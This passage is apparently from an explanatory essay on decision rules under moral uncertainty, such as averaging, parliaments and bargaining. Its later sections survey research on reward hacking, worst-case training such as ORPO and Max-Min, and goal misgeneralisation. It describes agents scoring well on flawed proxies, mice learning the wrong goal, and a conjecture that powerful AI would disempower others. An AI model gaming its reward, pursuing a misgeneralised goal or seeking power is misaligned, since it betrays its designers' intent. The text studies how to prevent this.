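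The rule also depends on how finely the agent divides its theories. If the designers notice that u1 covers two slightly different views and give each 0.225, u2 becomes the favourite and the agent picks A. If they divide both u1 and u2 into five versions of 0.09 each, u3 becomes the favourite and the agent picks B. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) discusses a remedy by Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who count two theories as one only if the agent is certain that it will never face a choice on which they differ. That leaves very little credence for any single theory. In one example, Tracy is 98 per cent sure that benefits to the worse off matter more, but she divides this credence evenly among 98 versions that disagree in rare cases. Each version gets 1 per cent and utilitarianism gets the other 2 per cent, so she has to follow utilitarianism.

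Choosing the option most likely to be right avoids the counting problem but still ignores how serious a mistake would be. Suppose Susan is evenly divided over whether chimpanzees' welfare matters. One option is right if it doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does. A second is extremely wrong if it doesn't matter and right if it does, and a third is slightly wrong either way. MacAskill and colleagues think she should take the third option, even though she is certain it is wrong.

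### Averaging over theories

Susan weighs her credence in each moral theory against what is at stake if that theory is true. The main general proposal for doing this is to *maximise expected choiceworthiness*, which means choosing the option with the highest average choiceworthiness across the theories, weighted by credence.

MacAskill and colleagues defend maximizing expected value across moral theories by analogy with uncertainty about facts. Someone may be sure that it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether a chicken counts as one. She may not know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about which experiences matter, and it would be odd if she had to find out before deciding what to eat. The analogy holds even though moral truths, unlike the weather, are not a matter of chance. The thousandth digit of π is not a matter of chance either, but someone who hasn't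 worked it out should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the digit is 7.

The analogy supports averaging only if averaging is the right way to handle uncertainty about facts. MacAskill and colleagues accept this, and say that if people ought to be averse to risk, or if their credences are imprecise, the rule for values should change in the same way as the rule for facts. So someone who uses maxmin expected utility because of Ellsberg's urn example could accept the whole argument and apply that rule to moral theories.

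The best-known objection to averaging is *fanaticism*: a theory with a tiny credence can determine the decision if enough is at stake under it. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes a woman who is almost sure that insects cannot suffer. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, more than a billion per person, so even a very small credence that they suffer leads her to spend almost all her time and money on them. In the running table, multiplying every u3 score by ten makes the averaging agent switch from A to C. Multiplying them by more than 31.5 makes it pick B, although its credence in u3 is still 0.10.

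MacAskill and colleagues reply mainly that tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs cause the same trouble when the uncertainty is about facts, so the problem is not special to moral theories. They add that much depends on how the agent compares values across theories. Suppose a man can save ten lives by lying, and he has a 1 per cent credence in a theory on which lying is infinitely worse than letting people die. If he assumes that this theory and utilitarianism agree about the value of a life, the 1 per cent credence is enough to rule out lying. He could instead assume that they agree about how much a lie matters, in which case a life counts for infinitely less on the first theory than on utilitarianism. He could also divide his credence between the two assumptions. He should then lie if his credence in utilitarianism under the second assumption is at least a ninety-ninth of his credence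 in the ban on lying.

### Theories without a common unit

It is unclear what could make one way of putting different theories' values on a common scale the correct one. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, give the example of a policy that would halve people's average wellbeing but quadruple the population. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, favours the policy, and average utilitarianism opposes it. Neither theory determines whether adopting the policy is a worse mistake on the average view than rejecting it is on the total view, because each determines only how its own differences in value compare with one another.

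When an agent is uncertain between the total view and the average view, an arbitrary choice of common unit can determine almost all of its decisions. If the agent assumes that the two views agree about the value of worlds with one inhabitant, then in a world of billions far more is at stake on the total view, which determines nearly every choice even if the agent gives it low credence. If the agent instead assumes that they agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants, the average view determines nearly every choice.

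Cotton-Barratt and colleagues want a unit that gives theories "equal say", so that a theory's influence depends on its credence and not on the arbitrary scale of its scores. They prefer *variance normalisation*, which rescales each theory's scores to have the same variance (the average squared distance from their mean). The agent divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

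MacAskill and colleagues use geometry to explain why theories should be given equal variance. They treat a theory's scores as the coordinates of a point, with one coordinate per option. A theory that scores every option the same has no effect on the decision, so a natural measure of a theory's influence is its distance from the nearest theory of that kind. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's scores, so equal influence requires equal variance.

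In the running table, the standard deviations across the four options are about 4.77 for u1, 3.63 for u2 and 8.81 for u3.

| Option | u1 ÷ 4.77 | u2 ÷ 3.63 | u3 ÷ 8.81 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 2.10 | 2.75 | −2.27 | **1.96** |
| B | 0.84 | 1.10 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| C | 2.52 | 0.83 | 0 | 1.50 |

The agent still picks A, but its credence in u3 would now have to reach about one quarter, instead of one ninth, before it switched to C. The threshold rises because u3 had the largest spread, so normalisation shrinks its scores the most. Multiplying u3 by a million would change nothing, since its standard deviation would grow by the same factor. Variance normalisation therefore limits fanaticism, but it gives a designer worried about the loss of 20 less protection than ordinary averaging does.

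Ted Lockhart's older proposal equalises the gap between each theory's best and worst options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues object that this favours theories that sort nearly every option into permitted or forbidden. Suppose Sophie can save her family from a murderer by lying to him. She is 99 per cent sure of a utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1 per cent sure of an absolute ban on lying. With equal ranges, lying is as bad under the ban as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is under utilitarianism. Sophie would then have to tell the truth even if her credence in the ban were only one in a hundred million. Equalising variances instead reduces the ban's influence, because scores clustered at two extremes have a large variance for their range.

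If the agent normalises over only the options available to it, irrelevant options can change its choice, as they did with minimax regret. Suppose we add an option that scores −50 under u1 and u2 and 0 under u3. The agent would never choose it, but including it greatly increases the standard deviations of u1 and u2. Dividing by these larger numbers shrinks the gains from A, and the agent switches to C. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also prove that every method that normalises this way can produce a cycle, in which the agent prefers one option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. They prefer to normalise once, across all the options the agent might ever face. This also allows a decision about lying to matter more on one theory than on another, but they admit that people will often have very little idea how to do it.

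One might also object that fairness is owed to people, not theories. If little is at stake according to a theory, the agent should presumably represent its stakes as small. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether giving theories equal say has any bearing on how the theories really compare. They defend it for cases where no real comparison exists, and as a way to stop fanatical theories from dominating the agent's decisions.

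### A parliament of theories

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord 2021) develops Nick Bostrom's suggestion that an imaginary parliament make the agent's decisions, which requires no common unit of value across theories. Each theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates negotiate, and then each casts one vote. The delegates believe that an option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to offer a small minority something in return for its support. In fact the option with the most votes wins, so the agent never gets an option that almost nobody supported. Real delegates would eventually notice the deception, but Newberry and Ord can stipulate that imaginary ones do not.

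In Newberry and Ord's main example, Kira chooses between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40 per cent credence that only human welfare matters, 30 per cent that the welfare of animals such as pigs also matters but that of clams does not, 10 per cent that all animals matter, and 20 per cent that eating pork is forbidden. Pork pie is best on her favourite theory, and the linguine is most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord expect her parliament to choose the curry, because sixty of the hundred delegates strongly oppose the pie, ten strongly oppose the clams, and none strongly oppose the curry.

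A theory with a low credence has few delegates, and higher stakes do not give it more. Its delegates can still concentrate their influence by conceding matters they care little about in exchange for votes on those they care about most.

The delegates need something to trade, however. In the running table, 45 delegates favour C, 45 favour A and 10 favour B. No deal about this decision alone would benefit everyone who had to agree to it, so the delegates vote for their first choices. They believe a lottery will decide the outcome, and that lottery has an expected score of −8.9 under u3. The parliament instead counts the votes, and A and C tie.

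Newberry and Ord argue that a moral parliament can find compromises that averaging misses. Suppose two equally credible theories give one option the scores (1, 0), another (0, 1) and a third (0.4, 0.4). Averaging never selects the third, however the two theories' scores are scaled against each other. But delegates who judge lotteries by their average score would reject it too, because an even lottery between the other two options is worth 0.5 to each theory's delegates. The parliament would choose the third option only if its delegates disliked lotteries for some other reason.

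The parliament's choices can also form a cycle, as majority votes among three options sometimes do. If the parliament votes on one decision at a time, the agent may make a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than another series it could have made. A single vote on a lifetime of choices would prevent this, but nobody could work out the result. Newberry and Ord think some defect of this kind is almost unavoidable for any method that resists fanaticism.

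### Bargaining from a fallback

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the imagined negotiations with a formula, adapted from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. It requires a *disagreement point*, which is the outcome if the parties fail to agree. If dᵢ is the score of that outcome under theory i, and pᵢ is the credence in the theory, the agent chooses the option or lottery a that maximises the product

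Π (uᵢ(a) − dᵢ)^pᵢ,

considering only agreements that leave no theory's expected score below dᵢ.

The theories need no common scale. Doubling all the scores under one theory multiplies every product by the same number, and adding a constant changes uᵢ and dᵢ equally. Splitting a theory into two identical copies also makes no difference, since x^p × x^q = x^(p+q).

Let the disagreement point in the running table be the status quo, which scores (0, 0, 0). A is unacceptable because it loses 20 under u3. C has a product of 0 because it gains nothing under u3, and B has a product of about 3.48. A lottery between B and C does better than either. If the agent takes C with probability c and B otherwise, the expected scores are 4 + 8c, 4 − c and 1 − c, so it maximises

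(4 + 8c)^0.45 × (4 − c)^0.45 × (1 − c)^0.10.

The best value of c is 5/8. The expected scores are then (9, 3.375, 0.375), so all three hypotheses gain, and the product of their gains is about 4.21. Giving A any probability would lower this product. An agent that cannot use lotteries would choose B, as maximin does.

Taking the logarithm of the product gives Σ pᵢ ln(uᵢ(a) − dᵢ). This is the smooth rule with a curve that falls without limit as a score approaches its disagreement level. The steepness protects u3 even when its credence is tiny. At a credence of 0.001, with the rest split evenly, B's chance falls to about 0.6 per cent, but the agent still never takes A. Multiplying u3 by a million has no effect. So under the bargain, the expected score of a theory with low credence and high stakes rises very little above the status quo, but it cannot fall below it.

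This protection applies only to averages over known odds, and the smooth rule had the same weakness. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider a donor who is unsure whether to fight poverty or help animals. Bargaining theory can justify splitting his money between the causes, but under it, a suitably weighted coin toss to decide which cause gets the whole sum is equally good. They doubt that people who like to split donations would be just as happy with the toss.

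The result of bargaining also depends on whether the agent treats its decisions together or separately. Suppose Jenny is evenly split between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give a fixed sum either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. The donation matters much more under utilitarianism, while the killing matters much more under common-sense morality. If she bargains over both decisions together, she lets the two die and gives the money to reduce extinction risk, which scores 9 on both theories on a scale from −10 to 10. If she bargains over them separately, the theories conflict directly on each decision, so under the bargaining formula she tosses a coin for each, with a total expected score of 0 on both theories. Averaging avoids this problem as long as the theories treat the two decisions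 as independent.

### Choosing the fallback

The disagreement point is what happens if talks collapse. In a wage dispute, everyone knows roughly what that is, but moral theories do not really negotiate, so the designers have to choose it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several candidates, including doing nothing, the lowest score available under each theory, and a lottery that gives each theory's top-ranked option a probability equal to the credence in that theory. These give very different results in the running table.

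| Disagreement point | Its scores | Agreement | Expected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | (0, 0, 0) | C 62.5%, B 37.5% | (9, 3.375, 0.375) |
| Lowest available scores | (0, 0, −20) | A 69%, C 31% | (10.6, 7.8, −13.7) |
| Lottery over favourites | (10.3, 6.25, −8.9) | The same lottery | (10.3, 6.25, −8.9) |

If bargaining starts from the lowest scores, an expected loss of 13.7 under u3 counts as a gain, because the starting point under u3 is −20. If it starts from the lottery, no agreement can do better under every hypothesis, so the agent runs the lottery.

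A badly placed disagreement point can bring back fanaticism. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.99 in one theory and 0.01 in another. The first option is worth 1,000 on the first theory and 0.2 on the second, the second option is worth 995 and 1, and the disagreement point is worth 0 on both. The formula selects the second option because that option gives up only half a per cent of the gain on the first theory and multiplies the gain on the other by five. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that this can happen when disagreement would be far worse than either option on the theory with the higher credence but only slightly worse on the other. They think it unclear whether real cases are like this.

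Sometimes no option is an improvement under every hypothesis. If the set includes u4, the reverse of u1, and bargaining starts from the status quo, the only acceptable agreement is to do nothing. If bargaining instead starts from the lowest available scores, and u4 has a credence of 0.01, the agent acts, choosing A about 70 per cent of the time. Starting from the status quo protects u3 about as much as Taylor's rule did, with the same risk of paralysis.

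The fallback is easier to define when theories can divide resources between them, which they cannot do in the choice among A, B and C. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, gives each theory a share of the person's resources in proportion to its credence and lets imaginary representatives of the theories trade from there. The Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* similarly describes a donor with 60 per cent credence in a theory that favours global health, who considers giving that cause 60 per cent of her donations. High stakes do not increase a theory's share.

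In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of averaging with normalised scores. By the time they published *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they regarded the comparison as an open question.

### Rawls and Harsanyi

Few of these philosophers propose maximin for moral theories. The classic dispute about the rule concerned people's positions in society. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing whether they would be rich or poor, or what talents they would have. He argued that they would compare societies by the prospects of the worst off, and would therefore allow inequalities only if the worst off benefited from them.

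Rawls thought maximin suited only some decisions. He argued that it is reasonable in the original position because the choosers there have no sound basis for estimating probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and face alternatives with outcomes they could hardly accept.

The economist John Harsanyi attacked the maximin rule in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). He described a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job in the city and an excellent one in Chicago that they can take only if they fly there. The plane might crash, so under maximin the New Yorker should stay, however unlikely a crash is. He also described two patients with pneumonia and only enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer and would gain a few months. Under a rule that puts the worst off first, the patient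 with cancer gets the drug. Harsanyi thought that people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance should assume an equal chance of being anyone, which would lead them to choose the society with the highest average utility.

Rawls could answer that taking a job is nothing like choosing the rules of a society, since people can estimate the risk of a crash. The example also doesn't count against maxmin expected utility if the set of probabilities is narrow. Harsanyi's own assumption is harder to apply to values than to people, because a society has a definite number of members, while the number of moral theories depends on how someone counts them.

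Rawls's conditions are a useful test of when maximin is appropriate for values. In the running table, designers might well find A's loss of 20 unacceptable. But the most they can guarantee is the one point B gives under u3, and they would probably care about gains above that. C offers as much as 12 points and never falls below the status quo, so the case for choosing B is weak by Rawls's standards.

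### Uncertain objectives for machines

Some conflicts between values may have no acceptable resolution. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should therefore not have a utility function in the strict sense. He relies on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about conditions for ranking possible populations. One condition is that some population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living. Others favour equality, or hold that a population does not become worse if everyone in it gains and people with good lives join them. Each condition is attractive, but together they require a cycle in which each population is at least as good as the next and one is strictly better, so no complete, consistent ranking can satisfy them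 all.

Eckersley argues that soft minimums, parliaments and exchange rates between theories are still subject to these theorems. This seems right for any method that produces a complete ranking, but is less clear for a parliament, whose choices can form a cycle.

Eckersley's own remedy is to build uncertainty into the objective. An agent might treat some pairs of outcomes as incomparable, as in Bewley's incomplete preferences. Eckersley proves that such an agent must leave at least two comparisons in the cycle undecided, because if only one were undecided, the others would determine it.

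The agent could also assign each comparison a probability. Any consistent ranking must reject at least one step in the cycle, so the steps' probabilities of failing must add up to at least 1. With four steps, at least one must therefore have at least a 1/4 chance of failing, and with n + 1 steps, at least a 1/(n + 1) chance.

Eckersley suggests that such an agent might take the action most likely to be best if it leads by a set margin, and otherwise ask a person. In the running table, A and C are each best with probability 0.45, so the agent would ask. But if its credence in u2 were 0.8, it would probably take A without asking, because the rule ignores how much is at stake under u3.

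Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives will try to disempower only those who threaten a wide range of objectives. Uncertainty alone cannot produce this difference, because an agent that averages over its hypotheses maximises a single function, just as an agent with certain objectives does.

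Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman ran an early test of moral uncertainty in learning agents in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2021). Their agents had to balance a utilitarian theory against one that forbids causing harm. They acted in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards fewer. One training method had the theories compete by casting votes, and the other normalised the theories' preferences by variance. The voting method could miss a compromise that the variance method found, such as diverting the trolley with a switch instead of pushing someone in front of it. For both methods, Ecoffet and Lehman supplied the theories, the credences and the score for every harm.

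## What happened when worst-case rules were used to train agents?

Ecoffet and Lehman gave their agents several moral theories to balance. Engineers more often have a single reward function that they know is flawed. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most *reward*, a number it receives after each step. The reward is usually a proxy for what the designers want, and *reward hacking* means scoring well on that proxy by doing things they don't want. Designers often have a reference policy to compare the agent with, such as a program that imitates human drivers.

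Many methods for training under uncertainty resemble the economists' rules. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho, 2025) reinterprets a broad class of these methods as versions of ambiguity-averse choice, including maxmin expected utility.

### Lava, demonstrations and panels of reward models

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) tested an early method on a simulated robot called Rob. His designer, Alice, wants him to reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. She writes a reward function that works well in a training world without lava, but Rob then has to act in a world with lava.

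Rob treats Alice's reward function as evidence about what she wants, and works out how probable each possible true reward function is given that she chose this one for the training world. The training world had no lava, so functions that make lava harmless fit her choice about as well as functions that make it disastrous. Suppose each step scores −1, and Rob thinks a step on lava is equally likely to add −10, 0 or 10 points. A six-step route across two squares of lava averages −6 and a ten-step route around the lava scores −10, so a robot that maximizes the average score crosses the lava. A maximin robot goes around, because the short route could score as low as −26.

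In the experiments, the cautious robot avoided the lava, even in harder versions where it had no lava indicator and had to reason from raw observations. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), which builds on this work, lists several ways to compute a cautious plan. The robot can take the worst reward at each state or over a whole route, or it can compare each state with a fixed reference point. The state-by-state version is more pessimistic because the worst reward at each state can come from a different reward function, even though only one of those functions can be right.

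Maximin lets a single far-fetched reward function determine the plan, as u4 did in the running table. Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, used a less extreme measure for agents that learn from demonstrations. This measure, *conditional value at risk*, is the average over the worst share of cases, such as the worst fifth. Their method maximises a weighted sum of this and the ordinary average, with a weight the user chooses.

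In the running table, the worst fifth for A consists of u3, with a credence of 0.10, and another 0.10 of credence at a score of 10. The worst-fifth average is therefore −5 for A, compared with 2.5 for B and 1.5 for C. An agent that uses only this average picks B. If it gives equal weight to the overall average, it picks C, which has a combined score of 4.1, against 3.1 for B and 1 for A. It picks C whenever the weight on the overall average is between about 0.25 and 0.96. Adding u4 with a credence of 0.01 does not change the choice at equal weights, because u4 makes up only a twentieth of the worst fifth.

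Brown and colleagues report that their method performed better overall than earlier maximin and risk-neutral methods. But it needs credences over reward functions, and the standard way to get these from demonstrations involves solving the whole planning problem repeatedly.

The original method also did not handle continuous worlds. A successor, *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), uses gradient-based training, which suits larger problems. It can score an agent by how far the agent falls short of the demonstrator under each reward function, which makes copying the demonstrator a safe fallback. The agent can still do better than the demonstrator by visiting states it is confident are good and copying wherever it is unsure. The same training works with the exponential version of the smooth rule, which this literature calls the *entropic risk measure*.

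Developers of language models used a less demanding method, training several reward models and scoring each answer by the lowest of their scores or by some other cautious combination. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found that this reduced overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues, in *Helping or Herding?*, found that such ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the models shared some of their errors.

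Taking the minimum of several models' scores removes the errors that differ between models but leaves the ones they share. Suppose a short answer deserves 5 points and a long one deserves 4, and each model's score may be off by up to a point either way. If every model also overrates long answers by 3 points, the long answer scores at least 6 with all of them, while the short answer's lowest score may be 4. Maximin had the same problem when u3 was missing from the table.

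### A set defined by one number

Later work replaced the list of reward functions with a condition on how well the proxy correlates with the true reward. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) measure this correlation, r, over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. They define reward hacking as training on a correlated proxy that leads to a lower true reward than the reference policy gets.

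Their remedy, *occupancy-regularised policy optimisation* or ORPO, penalises a policy for reaching situations and taking actions in them at different rates from the reference policy. The usual penalty compares only the actions. A car that turns the wheel slightly more than its reference at every moment takes similar actions, but it soon ends up somewhere else. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty of the right form improves true reward, and ORPO beat the usual penalty in all their test environments.

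ORPO still relies on one proxy and adds a penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) instead applies maximin to a hypothesis set containing every reward function whose correlation with the proxy is r under the reference policy. Designers have to supply r but no longer have to think of u3 themselves.

An infinite set of reward functions sounds hard to search, but the worst case has a formula. Put both rewards on a scale where they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The true reward must then have the form

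true reward = r × proxy + √(1 − r²) × E,

where E also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and does not correlate with the proxy. Everything that designers do not know about the true reward is in E.

Let m be the new policy's mean proxy reward. The proxy part of the true reward then contributes r × m for certain. The harm that E can do depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference. To measure this, divide the new policy's rate of visiting each situation and action by the reference policy's rate, subtract 1, square the result and average over the reference policy's visits. This is the *chi-squared divergence*, D. Part of the movement, m², is what it takes to raise the proxy, and E cannot exploit that part because it does not correlate with the proxy. The lowest possible gain over the reference policy is therefore

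r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(D − m²),

in standard deviations of the true reward.

When r = 0.8 and m = 1, a divergence of D = 2 gives a guaranteed gain of 0.8 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2. If D is 4, the bound is 0.8 − 0.6 × √3, or about −0.24, so the policy may be worse than the reference. The bound reaches zero when D is about 2.8. In a one-step problem, a policy that always takes an action the reference takes one time in three has a divergence of 2. If the reference takes that action only one time in five, the divergence is 4. The same proxy score is therefore less trustworthy when it comes from actions the reference rarely takes.

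The true reward for an action that the reference policy never takes could be arbitrarily low. The correlation r depends only on what the reference policy does, so the reward for such an action could be −10 or minus a billion without changing r. A policy that takes the action even occasionally therefore has no guarantee.

An agent that copies the reference policy has m = 0 and D = 0, so its bound is 0. A perfectly trained agent's guarantee is therefore never below 0. But the guarantee is only as good as the reference policy, so if the reference drives badly, the agent may too.

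In theory, the two methods agree on which proxy-raising policies are sure to beat the reference, but they can rank those policies differently. On the same scale as the worst-case formula, ORPO maximises m − √(1 − r²) × √D. For policies that raise the proxy, both objectives are above zero exactly when m² is larger than (1 − r²) × D. But if r = 0.8, and one policy has m = 1 and D = 1 while another has m = 2 and D = 6, ORPO ranks the second higher (0.53 to 0.40) and the worst-case formula ranks the first slightly higher (0.80 to 0.75).

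### Five simulated tests

Liu and colleagues trained agents in five environments. All the agents saw only the proxy.

- In Traffic, self-driving cars merge onto a highway. The proxy rewards speed in place of short commutes.
- In Pandemic, the agent sets lockdown rules, and the proxy leaves out their political cost.
- In Glucose, it doses insulin for a simulated patient. The proxy counts the cost of treatment and ignores the health risk.
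- In Tomato, it waters plants on a grid, but the proxy adds a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler.
- In the language-model test, a small reward model with 70 million parameters is the proxy, and one with 8 billion parameters stands in for the truth.

They compared their method, Max-Min, with ORPO and with a better-trained version of ORPO. Except in the language-model test and small discrete worlds, these methods need a neural network, called a *discriminator*, to estimate how much more often the new policy visits each situation than the reference policy does. In the original ORPO code, the discriminator's loss in Traffic stayed at about 1.4, the same as if it always assigned a 50% probability to each policy. The penalty was therefore based on very poor estimates. Training the discriminator properly lengthened the Traffic runs from about 5 hours to 10, and the Glucose runs from 7 to 37.

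The next table gives the true reward in each environment's own units. The linear version of Max-Min, which assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features, ran in only two environments.

| Environment | Reference | ORPO | ORPO, better trained | Max-Min | Linear Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | **−666** | −799 | −750 | −675 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.06 | −11.01 | **−9.90** |
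| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | **−48.2** | – |
| Tomato | 5.96 | **9.10** | 7.96 | 8.24 | – |
| Language model | 15.97 | **16.51** | – | 16.32 | – |

Max-Min beat the reference policy in all five tests. The original ORPO did worse than the reference policy in Pandemic, which is reward hacking by the definition above, but it earned more true reward than Max-Min in Traffic, Tomato and the language-model test. ORPO had an unfair advantage, because its designers choose the strength of the penalty using the true reward, which nobody has in practice. According to their stated method, Liu and colleagues chose theirs without it.

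The worst-case scores look very different. The reference policy scores 0 on this measure.

| Environment | ORPO | ORPO, better trained | Max-Min | Linear Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −19,600 | −13,500 | **−268** | −11,900 |
| Pandemic | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | **−63** | −682,000 |
| Glucose | −27.5 | −8.8 | **−1.7** | – |
| Tomato | −1.51 | **−1.09** | −1.37 | – |
| Language model | −1.84 | – | **−0.10** | – |

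These figures leave out visits to places where the reference policy never goes, because the worst-case reward there has no lower limit. In Traffic, ORPO spent about 0.04 per cent of its time in such places and the better-trained version about half that, while the discriminator detected no such visits by Max-Min. In Tomato, the better-trained ORPO scores higher than Max-Min but makes about three times as many of these visits. If they were counted, Max-Min would score higher only if the reward in those places could be as low as about −13,500.

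Every score for Max-Min is negative, although copying the reference policy would have scored 0. In Traffic, Pandemic and Glucose, training even started from the reference policy. So training did not find the policy that maximizes its objective, and none of these agents is guaranteed to beat the reference. By the formula, a score of −268 at the correlation used in Traffic implies a divergence of about 80,000, compared with 2 or 4 in the worked example. The agents did well by the true reward in the experiments, but the theorem did not guarantee this.

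The language-model test also included an ensemble of five reward models, which reached a true reward of 16.12, only slightly above the reference's 15.97. Liu and colleagues conclude that ensembles alone are not enough. But this ensemble averaged its members' scores rather than taking the lowest. All five members also started from the same pre-trained model and differed only in their random seeds, so they probably shared many errors. The result is evidence against averaging similar models, but it doesn't show how well worst-case scoring with more varied models would have worked.

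### Does the worst-case score favour Max-Min?

Max-Min trains on the worst-case score itself, at the same value of r, while ORPO trains on a different quantity. Max-Min's lead on this score therefore shows mainly that its training had the intended effect. There is a similar doubt about the trap bandit result of Aryal and colleagues, which depended on the choice of opponent.

Another test is fairer because it measures average performance over many rewards, which Max-Min is not trained to maximize. For each of several correlation levels, Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of feature weights that satisfied the correlation condition and scored every trained policy on all of them. They used the features of the true reward, including those missing from the proxy. Max-Min had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations in Traffic and Pandemic. But every reward in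 the test still met the condition that Max-Min assumes.

Max-Min and the original ORPO are hard to tell apart on the true reward, which is the most independent check. Max-Min's clearest advantage was in Pandemic, where ORPO did some harm.

The linear version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features in the proxy, and its guarantee failed when that assumption did. Among such rewards, it was the only method whose worst case beat the reference, by 0.20 in Traffic and 0.65 in Pandemic. When Liu and colleagues widened the test to the features of the true reward, its worst case fell to 0.12 below the reference in Traffic and 0.17 below in Pandemic. That was worse than the general method in Traffic, which stayed at −0.06, but still better in Pandemic, where the general method's worst case was −1.11. The narrower set of rewards had allowed a stronger guarantee only because it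 left out commute time and political cost, which the designers cared about.

The linear method is still useful in practice because the weights in its worst-case reward show which features a trained policy is most exposed to. In Traffic, for example, the distance between cars had a high weight for every method. Designers could use these weights to correct the proxy before training again.

### Choosing the correlation

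The correlation r plays the same role as the choice of hypotheses in the running table. Setting r near 1 means trusting the proxy, while a low value allows for many more ways the proxy could be wrong. Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9, and the table shows how many of them led to a higher true reward than the reference policy's. For ORPO, they converted each r into a penalty strength.

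| Environment | Value of r used for Max-Min | Max-Min beats reference | ORPO beats reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | 2 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Glucose | 0.9 | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Tomato | 0.4 | 5 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Max-Min therefore protects against reward hacking only within a narrow range of r, which differs between environments. In Traffic, it scores about −750 at r = 0.3, but about −1,430 at 0.1 and −1,340 at 0.9. ORPO did poorly in Tomato partly because the conversion limited its penalty to a narrow range. With a wider search, ORPO had the best result there.

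Liu and colleagues attribute the failures at low r to too much caution, but a more likely explanation is that the training did not solve the problem it was set. The cautious choice in the formula is to stay close to the reference policy, which should produce a true reward close to the reference's. These agents did much worse than that.

Nobody knows the right r in advance. Liu and colleagues say they picked the value that gave the best worst-case score, but scores at different values of r are not comparable. The same Traffic policy scores −268 if r is 0.3, −82 if r is 0.5 and −22 if r is 0.9, so this procedure tends to favor higher values, which are more optimistic about the proxy. In Tomato, they used 0.4 although 0.2 had a better worst-case score (−0.72 against −1.37). Of the nine values, 0.4 gave the highest true reward and the fewest visits to states that the reference policy never reaches.

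They suggest estimating r from a sample of situations in which people can supply the true reward. If the correlation in 100 independent samples is 0.5, for example, a standard 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.63, and a cautious designer could use the lower figure. This works for health risk or commute time, which someone can eventually measure. If people disagree about what is good, they may have no true reward to supply.

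### Training on the largest regret

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, if the wrong goal and the intended one lead to the same behaviour during training. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that gets a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. Because the cheese is almost always in the top-left corner, the mouse may learn to run to the corner and ignore the cheese.

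Suppose the cheese is outside the corner in 1 per cent of the training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner still succeeds 99 per cent of the time. Training stops somewhere near the best average, so it can end with this mouse. If the cheese is never in the corner after training, the mouse may fail in every maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if the share of revealing mazes is no larger than the error that training tolerates, some policy passes the training and still pursues the wrong goal afterwards.

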